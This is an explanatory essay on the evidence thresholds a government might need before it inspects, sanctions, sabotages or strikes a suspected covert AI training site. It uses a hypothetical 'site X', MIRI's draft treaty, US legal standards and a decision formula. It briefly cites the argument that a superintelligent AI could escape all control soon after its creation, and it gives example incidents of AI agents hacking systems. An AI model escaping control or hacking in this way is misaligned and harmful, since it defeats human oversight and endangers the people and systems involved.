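# How certain a government must be before acting on intelligence about secret AI development

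## What a government has to decide when it suspects secret AI training

A state or company can train a powerful AI model in secret, and other governments may have to choose a response before they are certain what is happening. How sure they need to be is an old question in arms control, where intelligence services have long judged suspected weapons programmes on partial evidence. The question is newer for AI, and governments have agreed on very little. A covert AI project is AI development that its sponsors hide from other governments, whether or not any agreement forbids it.

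In a hypothetical example, a government's analysts have satellite images of some large buildings at site X in a rival state, and one human source who describes what is inside. Together, the images and the source suggest an undeclared cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip.) Site X may be a place for training a powerful new model, or it may be an ordinary cloud facility that rents computing power to businesses and whose owner has not told anyone abroad about it. The government has to decide what to do without knowing which it is.

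### What large-scale training needs, and what it leaves behind

Training a modern AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its performance. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. An H100 can carry out roughly 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, though a large cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Site X's 100,000 H100s would then deliver 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. By 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a digest of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Site X could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

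Hardware on that scale is hard to buy quietly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of the same draft treaty, puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, which would make the chips at site X worth about $3 billion. Most AI chips also come through a narrow supply chain: Nvidia designs them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces them, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Even without cooling, 100,000 of them could draw 70 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 American homes use on average. That takes a large grid connection or a private power plant, and nearly all of the energy becomes heat that has to be removed from the building. The operators also need specialists who can keep one training run going across thousands of chips,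 and these specialists have former colleagues and careers that others can follow. Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips through supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and state intelligence.

Lawful work leaves the same traces. A company that runs finished models for paying customers, which engineers call inference, buys the same chips and needs much the same power, cooling and staff. Under the draft treaty, inspectors monitoring a known facility would start by working out whether its chips were doing inference or training, and Scher and colleagues expect that they would initially need continuous physical access to the chips to do so. An analyst with a satellite image has no such access. Power use might give a hint, since customer demand varies with the time of day while a training run continues through the night, but an operator who fills idle hours with other jobs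 would blur the pattern.

A site may be kept secret for reasons other than AI training. A cloud company may hide a new site from its competitors. A ministry may use a secret site for weather models or code-breaking. An owner who obtained chips despite American export controls may be hiding the purchase, whatever the chips are used for.

### Three questions inside one suspicion

When officials ask whether "the site is real", they may be asking whether a hidden facility exists, whether anyone in it is training a powerful model, or whether that training would break a rule or pose a grave threat. Satellite images mostly help establish whether the facility exists and give little evidence of how it is used. The human source at site X may be more useful on that question, provided that he or she has been inside and knows what the machines are running. To judge the threat, a government would also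 need some idea of how capable the model will be and what its owners want it for.

The probabilities multiply. Written out, with the vertical bar meaning "given that",

P(facility, training and threat) = P(facility) × P(training | facility) × P(threat | facility and training).

If each of the three terms on the right were 80 per cent, their product would be about 51 per cent. (These figures are illustrative, not estimates for site X.) So a minister who hears that the analysts are "80 per cent sure about the site" should ask which of these probabilities they mean.

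A secret training run can also break the rules without adding much danger. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can download either model. A state that secretly repeated such a run would violate the treaty but add little new danger. It is more worrying that a run within the limit could eventually produce something dangerous, because training methods keep improving and a run of a given size yields a more capable model each year.

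### Two kinds of error and two kinds of threshold

A government can be wrong about site X in two ways. A false positive means treating harmless activity as a covert AI project. A mistaken diplomatic question may cause some embarrassment, while a mistaken missile strike would kill people in a cloud facility and might start a war. A false negative means failing to recognise or respond to a real covert AI project. This includes cases where analysts read the evidence correctly but ministers don't act on their report.

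How bad a false negative would be depends on what a government believes about AI, and governments may differ sharply. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A government that agrees, and that thinks the model at site X could bring such a catastrophe closer, will tolerate many false positives. A government that sees AI as an industrial race will not, because it would lose only some of its lead by missing a project. Either government can reduce both errors at once only by getting better evidence. With the same evidence, acting more readily means missing fewer real projects but hitting more harmless sites.

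The base rate is the proportion of sites or actors under examination that are committing real violations. If 10 out of every 1,000 large undeclared data centres concealed a forbidden training run, the base rate would be 1 per cent, and an analyst should start from that figure before weighing evidence specific to site X. Nobody knows the real base rate for covert AI projects. Nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of confirmed and refuted suspicions, but no international body has ever inspected data centres for secret training.

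Compute thresholds and action thresholds are easy to confuse. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty. An action threshold is the lowest probability of a covert AI project at which a given response is better than the alternatives. Each response has its own action threshold. A government can request an explanation on a weak suspicion, but it needs to be more certain before ordering an air strike. Negotiators could therefore agree on a compute threshold without knowing at what probability any of them would act.

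### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No binding international agreement currently limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Unless its owners had made a separate promise, site X could not be breaking any international rule on training, so the third question would be only whether the site posed a threat.

The United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI, have held talks about it on and off since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Even so, the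 two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks on an emergency channel resumed in May 2026, after both governments were alarmed by Anthropic's model Mythos, which is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 but did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did agree to hold a regular dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not for AI far smarter than people at everything. China's Commerce Ministry (商务部) added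 that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue and had already held its first session. Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The channel looks better suited to reporting accidents than to raising suspicions. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had in mind events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, the China specialist Paul Triolo, said the two governments would still have to settle how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Nothing obvious would stop a government from also using the channel to ask about an undeclared data centre, though that is not an incident of this kind.

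Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the talks, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). A day later he announced that the two sides had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The only guardrail that officials have described is that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, which covers the use of AI but not its training. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

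Little has changed since. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but neither government appears to have published a result. On 3 December the White House met American AI companies that had signed its voluntary accord. Their promises include an external auditor for model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. This may help Washington learn more about its own companies, but it will not help with a site in a rival state. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

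### Proposals that would force the decision

Under several proposals for controlling advanced AI, governments would regularly have to make decisions like the one about site X. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until they can do it safely. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a monitored facility. As a last resort, members could use force against a project to build superintelligence.

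The limit on clusters is so low because large clusters can train quickly. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Site X would need seven hours, so a forbidden run there would probably be over before an outsider noticed it. The limit also makes a violation easier to prove, because under the treaty an unmonitored site X would be illegal even if its chips had never trained anything. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

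"AI 2040: Plan A" is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which earlier wrote the forecast "AI 2027". It describes the course the group thinks events should take, in which the American and Chinese governments step in and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Such a plan depends on each government being able to tell whether the other is keeping to the agreement.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether controlling big data centres would be enough. One thought that researchers would probably find a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If the first reader is right, a future covert AI project may not need anything like site X, and a government that watches for chips and power stations will miss it. To address this risk, MIRI's draft restricts some AI research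 as well as computation.

Deterrence by threatened sabotage needs no treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known version, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It holds that a state making an aggressive bid to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing the data centres. Whether such threats would keep the peace is disputed, but they do require a government to find the project in time and to decide how likely it must be that a suspected site houses the project before anyone attacks it.

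## The possible responses and the evidence that rules demand for each

A government that suspects a covert AI project can, in rough order of severity, collect more intelligence, put a private question to the other government, ask for an inspection, restrict trade, sabotage the project or attack the site. The more severe responses generally do more to hinder a real project, but they also do more harm if the suspicion is wrong. The responses also differ in how much they reveal about the government's sources, and a source usually stops providing intelligence once the other side discovers it.

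### Six responses, from more collection to attack

Collecting more intelligence on the invented site X could mean pointing satellites at its power lines, tracing chip shipments or asking the human source for more detail. None of this stops a real project, and every day of waiting lets a cluster of that size perform another 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the site is an ordinary cloud facility, the collection harms almost nobody, and the government can stop whenever it likes. The main risk is to the human source, who may have to ask colleagues odd questions or photograph equipment to satisfy the analysts.

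Asking the rival government privately carries little more risk. If the suspicion is right, the rival's officials will probably deny it, but they will also know they are being watched, and they may pause the project or hide it better. Even a denial is useful if analysts can check its details later. If the suspicion is wrong, the facility's owner may have to explain a business it wanted to keep quiet. The government cannot take the question back, and the wording can reveal the source of the intelligence. A question about the work in one particular hall suggests a source who has been inside, whereas a question about a new electrical substation could be based on a commercial satellite photograph.

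In a challenge inspection, inspectors enter a suspected site at short notice. They can look at the machines, which satellites can't do, and a visit that finds nothing clears an innocent owner. But they may also see customers' data or unrelated military work, and that exposure can't be undone. The government requesting the inspection usually has to show its evidence to other governments first, possibly including some friendly to the suspect. No agreement currently gives anyone a right to inspect a data centre for secret training, so inspectors could enter site X only if the host state invited them.

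Export restrictions and sanctions come next. Site X already has its chips, so an export ban would mainly slow its expansion and make repairs harder. If the site is harmless, the ban hurts an honest company, its customers and its foreign suppliers. A government can lift the ban later, but by then the company may have switched suppliers or gone bankrupt. The owner will learn from a public listing that it is under suspicion, but officials can often justify the listing with customs records and other open material, without exposing a secret source.

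Sabotage could mean corrupting a training run or wrecking the cooling system. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and Israel reportedly built it together. Sabotage usually delays a real project without ending it. In a cloud facility, the same operation could take down a hospital's records. The owner can replace broken hardware, but the attacker can't recall malicious code once the victim has a copy, and the victim's investigation may close off the access that made the attack possible. Governments like sabotage partly because they can deny it, but if they do, no one has to find out whether the target was innocent.

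A military attack could destroy site X in one night, but it would not destroy copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere or the researchers' knowledge. If the analysts are wrong, the attacker cannot undo the deaths of technicians and perhaps people living nearby, and the rival may strike back. Other governments will also demand proof, so the attacker may have to publish intelligence that it had kept secret through every earlier step.

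### "Credible information" and "credible evidence" in the draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty sets evidence rules for both inspections and attacks. It has two versions: one on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and the text by Scher and colleagues.

Article X in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let a new international agency inspect a suspected site "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". A member state can request an inspection or the agency's analysts can prompt one, but a majority of the agency's Executive Council must approve it. The host state must then grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. The agency can conduct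 at most 20 inspections a year in any one country, unless the council votes to change that quota. Negotiators of nuclear test bans argued over similar quotas.

Nobody could empty site X in 24 hours, since 100,000 chips would fill about 12,500 eight-chip servers. But a day is long enough to delete the records of a training run or to finish a forbidden one. Inspectors would therefore almost certainly find the illegal cluster but might not learn what it had been used for.

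The two versions differ most in who decides. Under Article III in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council has 15 members with one vote each: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Eight members could vote to send inspectors to site X even if a permanent member objected. Scher and colleagues keep the phrase "credible information", the 24 hours and the 20 inspections, but they require consensus on a council that starts with only two members, the United States and China. Their Article X makes no exception for the accused, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil by refusing to accept the evidence against it.

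Their version could also expose sources. Whistleblowers who provide "credible information" in good faith get protection from retaliation, a right to asylum and a promise that officials will reveal their identity only when strictly necessary. But the treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing, without filtering. A detailed report about a hidden American or Chinese site would therefore reach the government hiding it, and the details might be enough to identify the whistleblower.

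Article XII of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers sabotage and force. A member may take "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is "conducting or imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence) in violation of the treaty. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military means. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, but it need not publish its evidence. The council reviews every action afterwards.

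Scher and colleagues use the same evidence clause. If the council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the remedies in their Article XI, such as extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware and sanctions. Most of these are better suited to a state that has trained a forbidden model than to one that has attacked the wrong site.

The phrases "credible information" and "credible evidence" may be too similar to separate the grounds for an inspection from the grounds for a strike. "Information" may suggest a tip and "evidence" something firmer, but the two articles define neither word. "Credible" describes whether a source or report deserves belief, not how probable the accusation has to be. The human source at site X could be entirely credible about the rows of chips and have no idea what they are computing. A government that was eager to act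 could call a report credible information and later call the same report credible evidence.

The clauses on inspections and strikes differ mainly in what the evidence has to show. The draft treaty's "dangerous AI activities" include having undeclared chips, so evidence that site X holds 100,000 of them would justify an inspection. A strike requires evidence of work aimed at superintelligence. An undeclared cloud facility would break the treaty, but Article XII would not permit a strike on it.

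Other safeguards are weaker than they look. A state may skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a site that can finish a forbidden run in seven hours nearly always creates a time-sensitive situation. The list of milder steps does not include inspections. A single member can launch a strike on its own reading of the evidence, even though an inspection needs the council's approval.

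Scher and colleagues hope members will wait for a ruling before acting, and they set short deadlines to make the wait tolerable. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But site X could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in five days, 17 times the draft's limit for a training run. To keep inspections and strikes separate, a treaty would have to specify who judges the evidence and how probable the violation must be, preferably as a number.

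### Standards that American officials already use

American export law is more exact about evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive American-controlled goods. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* (December 2024 version) allows officials to list an entity if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials must therefore be able to state their facts, but those facts need only support a reasonable belief that a significant risk exists. A record of chips shipped to site X under a false description might be enough, even if nobody knew what the chips were for.

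BIS may also list a company that prevents officials from checking how it uses American goods, or one whose host government refuses to cooperate with such checks. An honest cloud company in a rival state could therefore be listed because of its own government's secrecy. BIS can remove an entity that no longer poses a significant risk. It can also restrict a particular sale by notifying the exporter directly, which reveals less than a public listing.

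Punishing someone requires more proof. In administrative cases, BIS must prove a violation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it probably happened. A judge applied this standard in BIS's *Final Decision and Order* against Wayne LaFleur, who had exported a vessel to Cuba without a licence. In BIS's *Export privileges, actions affecting*, a case against BiB Industrie-Handel and Mangelsen, the judge found seven charges proved and two unproved, and recommended that each respondent pay $77,000 and lose export privileges for 20 years. Under BIS procedure, judges must dismiss any charge for which the evidence is insufficient. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in any American criminal case.

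A listing can cost a company far more than a $77,000 fine, yet it requires weaker proof because it is meant to prevent a future act rather than punish a past one, and because officials can withdraw it. The same reasoning would let a government act early against a suspected AI project, as long as it chose measures it could reverse and reversed them when the suspicion faded.

American rules are strictest about killing people. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) governed drone strikes and other operations outside the United States and areas of active hostilities. Barring extraordinary circumstances, officials needed "near certainty" that the intended target was where they planned to strike and that the strike would not injure or kill any non-combatants. For lethal strikes, they also had to conclude that capture was not feasible, that the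 local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that there was no other reasonable alternative.

These rules show what a cautious standard might look like, although they covered terrorist suspects and would not have governed a strike on another state's data centre. For site X, officials would need near certainty that the building housed a dangerous training run and that no civilians would die. Even perfect intelligence about the chips would not satisfy the second condition if technicians worked there through the night.

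The standard changed in Donald Trump's first term, when the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) replaced the 2013 guidance. The new rules still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, but they let agencies propose variations. Censors redacted the part of the published copy that states how certain officials had to be that the target was present. Common Dreams (2021), citing the New York Times, reported that the rules for certain countries often required near certainty only that women and children would not be harmed, while "reasonable certainty" was enough for adult men.

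In October 2022 President Biden tightened the rules again. According to Kokotakis (2023), they required near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, and the president's permission for strikes outside conventional war zones. President Trump rescinded Biden's policy on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 principles, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then signed a directive loosening controls on commanders. The policy changed three times between 2017 and 2025, and the 2017 principles also preserve the president's power to authorise action inconsistent with them. Such a standard might not protect a rival's harmless site or restrain a determined president, so neither the rival nor American officials could count on it.

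### What a state must prove when it claims self-defence

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Force in self-defence must be necessary, meaning that peaceful measures would not be enough, and proportionate to the attack.

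A state that wants to strike first must also show that the attack it fears is imminent. The classic formula comes from an 1841 letter by Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, about a British raid on the American steamer *Caroline*. Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments accept a pre-emptive strike, meaning one against an attack that is about to begin. Others read Article 51 of the UN Charter as requiring an attack to have started. Far fewer accept a preventive strike, meaning one against a danger that may develop later.

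The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Oil Platforms* (2003) comes closest to establishing how strong the proof must be to justify using force. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker, near Kuwait and injured six of the crew. Three days later, US Navy destroyers attacked Iranian oil platforms, and Iran eventually sued the United States. The court held that a state cannot simply decide for itself that force was necessary. The United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, that the attack was grave enough to count as an armed attack, that its own response was necessary and proportional, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets.

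The American lawyers produced aerial or satellite photographs of missile sites under Iranian control, an expert's statement on fragments of similar missiles, and testimony from two Kuwaiti officers, one of whom said he had watched the missile's path. Iran replied that the photographs were unclear and that Iraq could have fired the missile. The International Court of Justice found the American evidence insufficient. It did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired the missile, because the United States had the burden of proof. But the court also rejected Iran's claim that the attacks had violated a commercial treaty between the two countries.

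The government in the site X example has much the same kind of evidence, namely satellite images and a witness. In 1987, moreover, everyone agreed that a missile had hit a ship and the argument was about who had fired it, whereas the site X example involves no attack.

Judge Rosalyn Higgins agreed with the outcome but objected that the court had never said how much proof it required. A mine had damaged an American warship in 1988, and other mines in the same area had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Higgins (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, replied that without a stated standard, no one could know why the evidence was not conclusive. In 1949 the court had asked for proof that left "no room for reasonable doubt", while in 1986 it had simply called some evidence "insufficient". Higgins found general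 agreement only that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence.

Later scholarship has not settled the matter. According to *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, an implicit standard was emerging by the time of *Oil Platforms*, but the court's 2005 judgment in a case between Congo and Uganda made the standard unclear again. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) distinguishes three standards in the court's cases. Under one, evidence that the other side fails to rebut counts as conclusive. If a court applied that standard to site X, a government that refused to answer questions would strengthen the case against itself.

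Some scholars, including Mary Ellen O'Connell, argue that a state claiming self-defence should have "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than a preponderance but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. This seems a sensible compromise, because the accusation could start a war but a state can seldom gather courtroom proof on a rival's territory. However, governments have not agreed to be bound by this standard, and most disputes over the use of force never reach a court.

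### Why a preventive attack on a training site fits these rules poorly

Training a model is not an armed attack. It harms another country only if the run succeeds, the model is dangerous, and its owners then misuse it or lose control of it, and each of these steps is uncertain. Imminence in Webster's sense is therefore hard to show during training. Proportionality is also hard to judge, because there is no attack to measure the response against. To show necessity, the government would have to explain why questions, inspections and sanctions could not work. It would also have to show that a building that may serve ordinary businesses was a legitimate military target.

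A state might try to justify sabotage as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful measure short of force that international law sometimes allows against a state that has wronged it. But the wrong must be real, and a state that misjudges this acts unlawfully itself. Unless a treaty such as MIRI's were in force, the secrecy of site X alone would not justify countermeasures.

MIRI's draft also makes the case for force. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten everyone, and that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions" under Article 51. Lawyers would call most of these actions preventive rather than pre-emptive. The reasoning is that if a superintelligent system could escape all control soon after its creation, a government that waited for an armed attack would act too late. Imminence would then depend on whether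 the last chance to stop the danger was about to pass, rather than on whether an attack was about to begin.

This argument has some force for a project that is close to building superintelligence, if one accepts MIRI's view of what would follow. It is much weaker for site X, where the government does not know whether anyone is training a model, let alone whether the model would be superintelligent or whether this is the last chance to intervene. Almost any large undeclared data centre would become a lawful target if governments could treat the worst possible use of its chips as imminent.

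The draft also relies on consent. Members promise in advance not to treat measured Protective Actions as aggression or retaliate against them. This could calm a crisis between members, but it would not remove every legal problem, because obligations under the UN Charter override those in other treaties. The draft also allows attacks on states that never joined, which would have made no such promise. The Security Council could authorise force against a project that it considered a threat to peace, even without an armed attack. But China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France could each veto this, so the Council could not authorise force against several of the countries most able to build a site X.

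Governments sometimes claim self-defence when they bomb facilities whose products they fear. The United States invoked collective self-defence under Article 51 for its air strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Scher and colleagues count those strikes among the precedents for their Article XII. But Israel and Iran were already at war, and the White House could point to Iranian missiles that American forces had helped to shoot down. An attack on site X would not follow any such fighting.

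## Calculating how probable a violation must be before each response is justified

Legal phrases such as "credible evidence" and "clear and convincing" leave a government free to decide how probable a violation must be. It can instead calculate the required probability for each response by estimating how much good the response would do against a real covert AI project and how much harm it would do at a harmless site. Ministers will argue about the estimates, but they can use the calculation to see which disagreements affect the decision.

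### The threshold formula

Call the probability that the suspicion is true p. If it is true, a response brings a net benefit B, which is the harm it prevents minus what the response itself costs. If the suspicion is false, the response has a cost C and prevents nothing. Doing nothing counts as zero. On average, then, responding beats doing nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

Collecting the terms with p on the left gives p × (B + C) > C. The break-even probability, which is the action threshold, is therefore

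p* = C / (B + C).

If a mistaken response does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90 per cent.

Doctors have used this rule for decades, because they often have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the rule its classic statement in medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write their threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), which is the same formula with C replaced by H, the net harm of treating a healthy patient. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of a diagnostic test that carries risks of its own. The doctor then has two thresholds, and should withhold treatment below the lower one, test first between them, and treat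 at once above the higher one.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that when a disease is diagnosed by the same event that treatment is meant to prevent, an analyst can easily count the same risk twice, once in the probability of disease and once in the benefit of treatment. For example, doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot only when a new clot appears, and the treatment is meant to prevent new clots. A government would make the same mistake if it defined p as the probability that a site will produce a catastrophic model, and then discounted the catastrophe again because it might not happen. It is cleaner to define p as the probability that forbidden training is taking place and to include the chance of disaster in B.

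The formula can also be used to work out what a given standard of proof assumes about harms and benefits. Waxman (2009), in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*, argues that rules of evidence for attacking suspected weapons programmes reflect policy choices about which risks to accept. If "clear and convincing" evidence means a probability of about 75 per cent, a lawyer who requires it before a strike is assuming that a mistaken strike does three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

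### Costs and thresholds for site X

Site X and all the figures that follow are invented. Suppose the rival state has agreed not to carry out large training runs, so a covert AI project at site X would be a violation. If nobody responded, the violation would do 1,000 units of harm to the suspicious government. The units combine deaths, lost money and lost security, and only the ratios between amounts matter.

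| Response | Loss averted if the violation is real | Cost of the response if the violation is real | Net benefit B | Cost C if the site is harmless | Threshold against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 300 | 5 | 295 | 5 | 1.7% |
| Sanctions | 500 | 60 | 440 | 60 | 12% |
| Strike | 900 | 200 | 700 | 600 | 46% |

An inspection averts less than a third of the loss because the owners may hide the work or carry on with it. Sanctions do the same amount of harm whether or not the suspicion is true. A mistaken strike does three times as much harm as a justified one, because the attacker would have killed people doing ordinary work and would have no violation to show other governments.

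The thresholds in the last column are misleading because they compare each response only with doing nothing. Suppose the analysts put p at 50 per cent. A strike would then be worth 0.5 × 700 − 0.5 × 600, or 50 units, which is better than doing nothing. But sanctions would be worth 190 units and an inspection 145. A government that bombed site X because the probability had passed 46 per cent would be 140 units worse off, on average, than if it had imposed sanctions.

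Doing nothing is the wrong comparison when the government has something better to do. It should ask what a harsher response adds to the next milder one. Compared with sanctions, a strike brings 700 − 440 = 260 more units if the violation is real, and costs 600 − 60 = 540 more if it is not. The formula works on these differences in the same way:

p* = 540 / (260 + 540) = 67.5 per cent.

Sanctions gain 145 units more than an inspection if there is a violation and lose 55 more if there isn't, so their threshold is 55/200, or 27.5 per cent. The government should leave site X alone if the probability of a violation is below 1.7 per cent, ask for an inspection between 1.7 and 27.5 per cent, impose sanctions between 27.5 and 67.5 per cent, and consider a strike only above 67.5 per cent.

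The threshold for a strike therefore depends partly on how good the alternatives are. If sanctions were unavailable, perhaps because the rival made its own chips, the government would have to compare a strike with an inspection, and the strike threshold would fall to 59.5 per cent. So a government that wants to avoid attacking data centres could start by improving its sanctions and inspections.

The calculation treats the decision as a single choice, but a government can inspect first and impose sanctions later, and waiting for better evidence may itself have value.

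### How the threshold moves with the stakes

If an unanswered violation would cause a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, and each response still averted the same share of it, a strike would avert 9,000 and bring a net benefit of 8,800. Sanctions would bring a net benefit of 4,940, which is 3,860 less. A mistaken strike would still do 540 units more harm than mistaken sanctions, because a harmless cloud facility would hold the same number of people as before. The strike threshold would therefore fall to 540/(3,860 + 540), or about 12 per cent.

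This makes a strike look far too easy to justify, because the example has not yet included retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that states would resort to preventive war over AI. Destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Suppose that bombing site X carries a 5.4 per cent chance of a war that would cause a loss of 100,000 units, which makes the expected loss 5,400. The rival might retaliate whether or not it had been cheating, so the risk of war takes 5,400 off the benefit of a correct strike and adds 5,400 to the loss from a mistaken one.

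The net benefit of a correct strike is then 3,400 units, which is less than the 4,940 from sanctions. Sanctions are better even if the government is certain of the violation, so no probability of a violation justifies the strike. At these stakes, any chance of such a war above about 3.9 per cent also rules out the strike. Ministers who believed the risk was that high could reject a strike without asking the analysts how likely site X was to be real.

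Moral views can also change the thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the formula for patients who mind harm from treatment more than harm from the disease. Similarly, a government might think that harm it inflicts counts for more than harm it fails to prevent. If it gave double weight to all the harm from its own responses, the strike threshold in the original example, with a loss of 1,000 and no risk of war, would rise from 67.5 to 90 per cent. That is close to the "near certainty" of the American drone rules, although nobody derived those rules this way.

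### The one percent doctrine

The best-known proposal for a very low threshold came out of a White House meeting in November 2001. TIME's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway* recounts that the CIA had learned that Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist in Kandahar. According to a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, which he read from in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Dick Cheney, then the US vice president, said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". He added that the matter was not about finding a preponderance of evidence.

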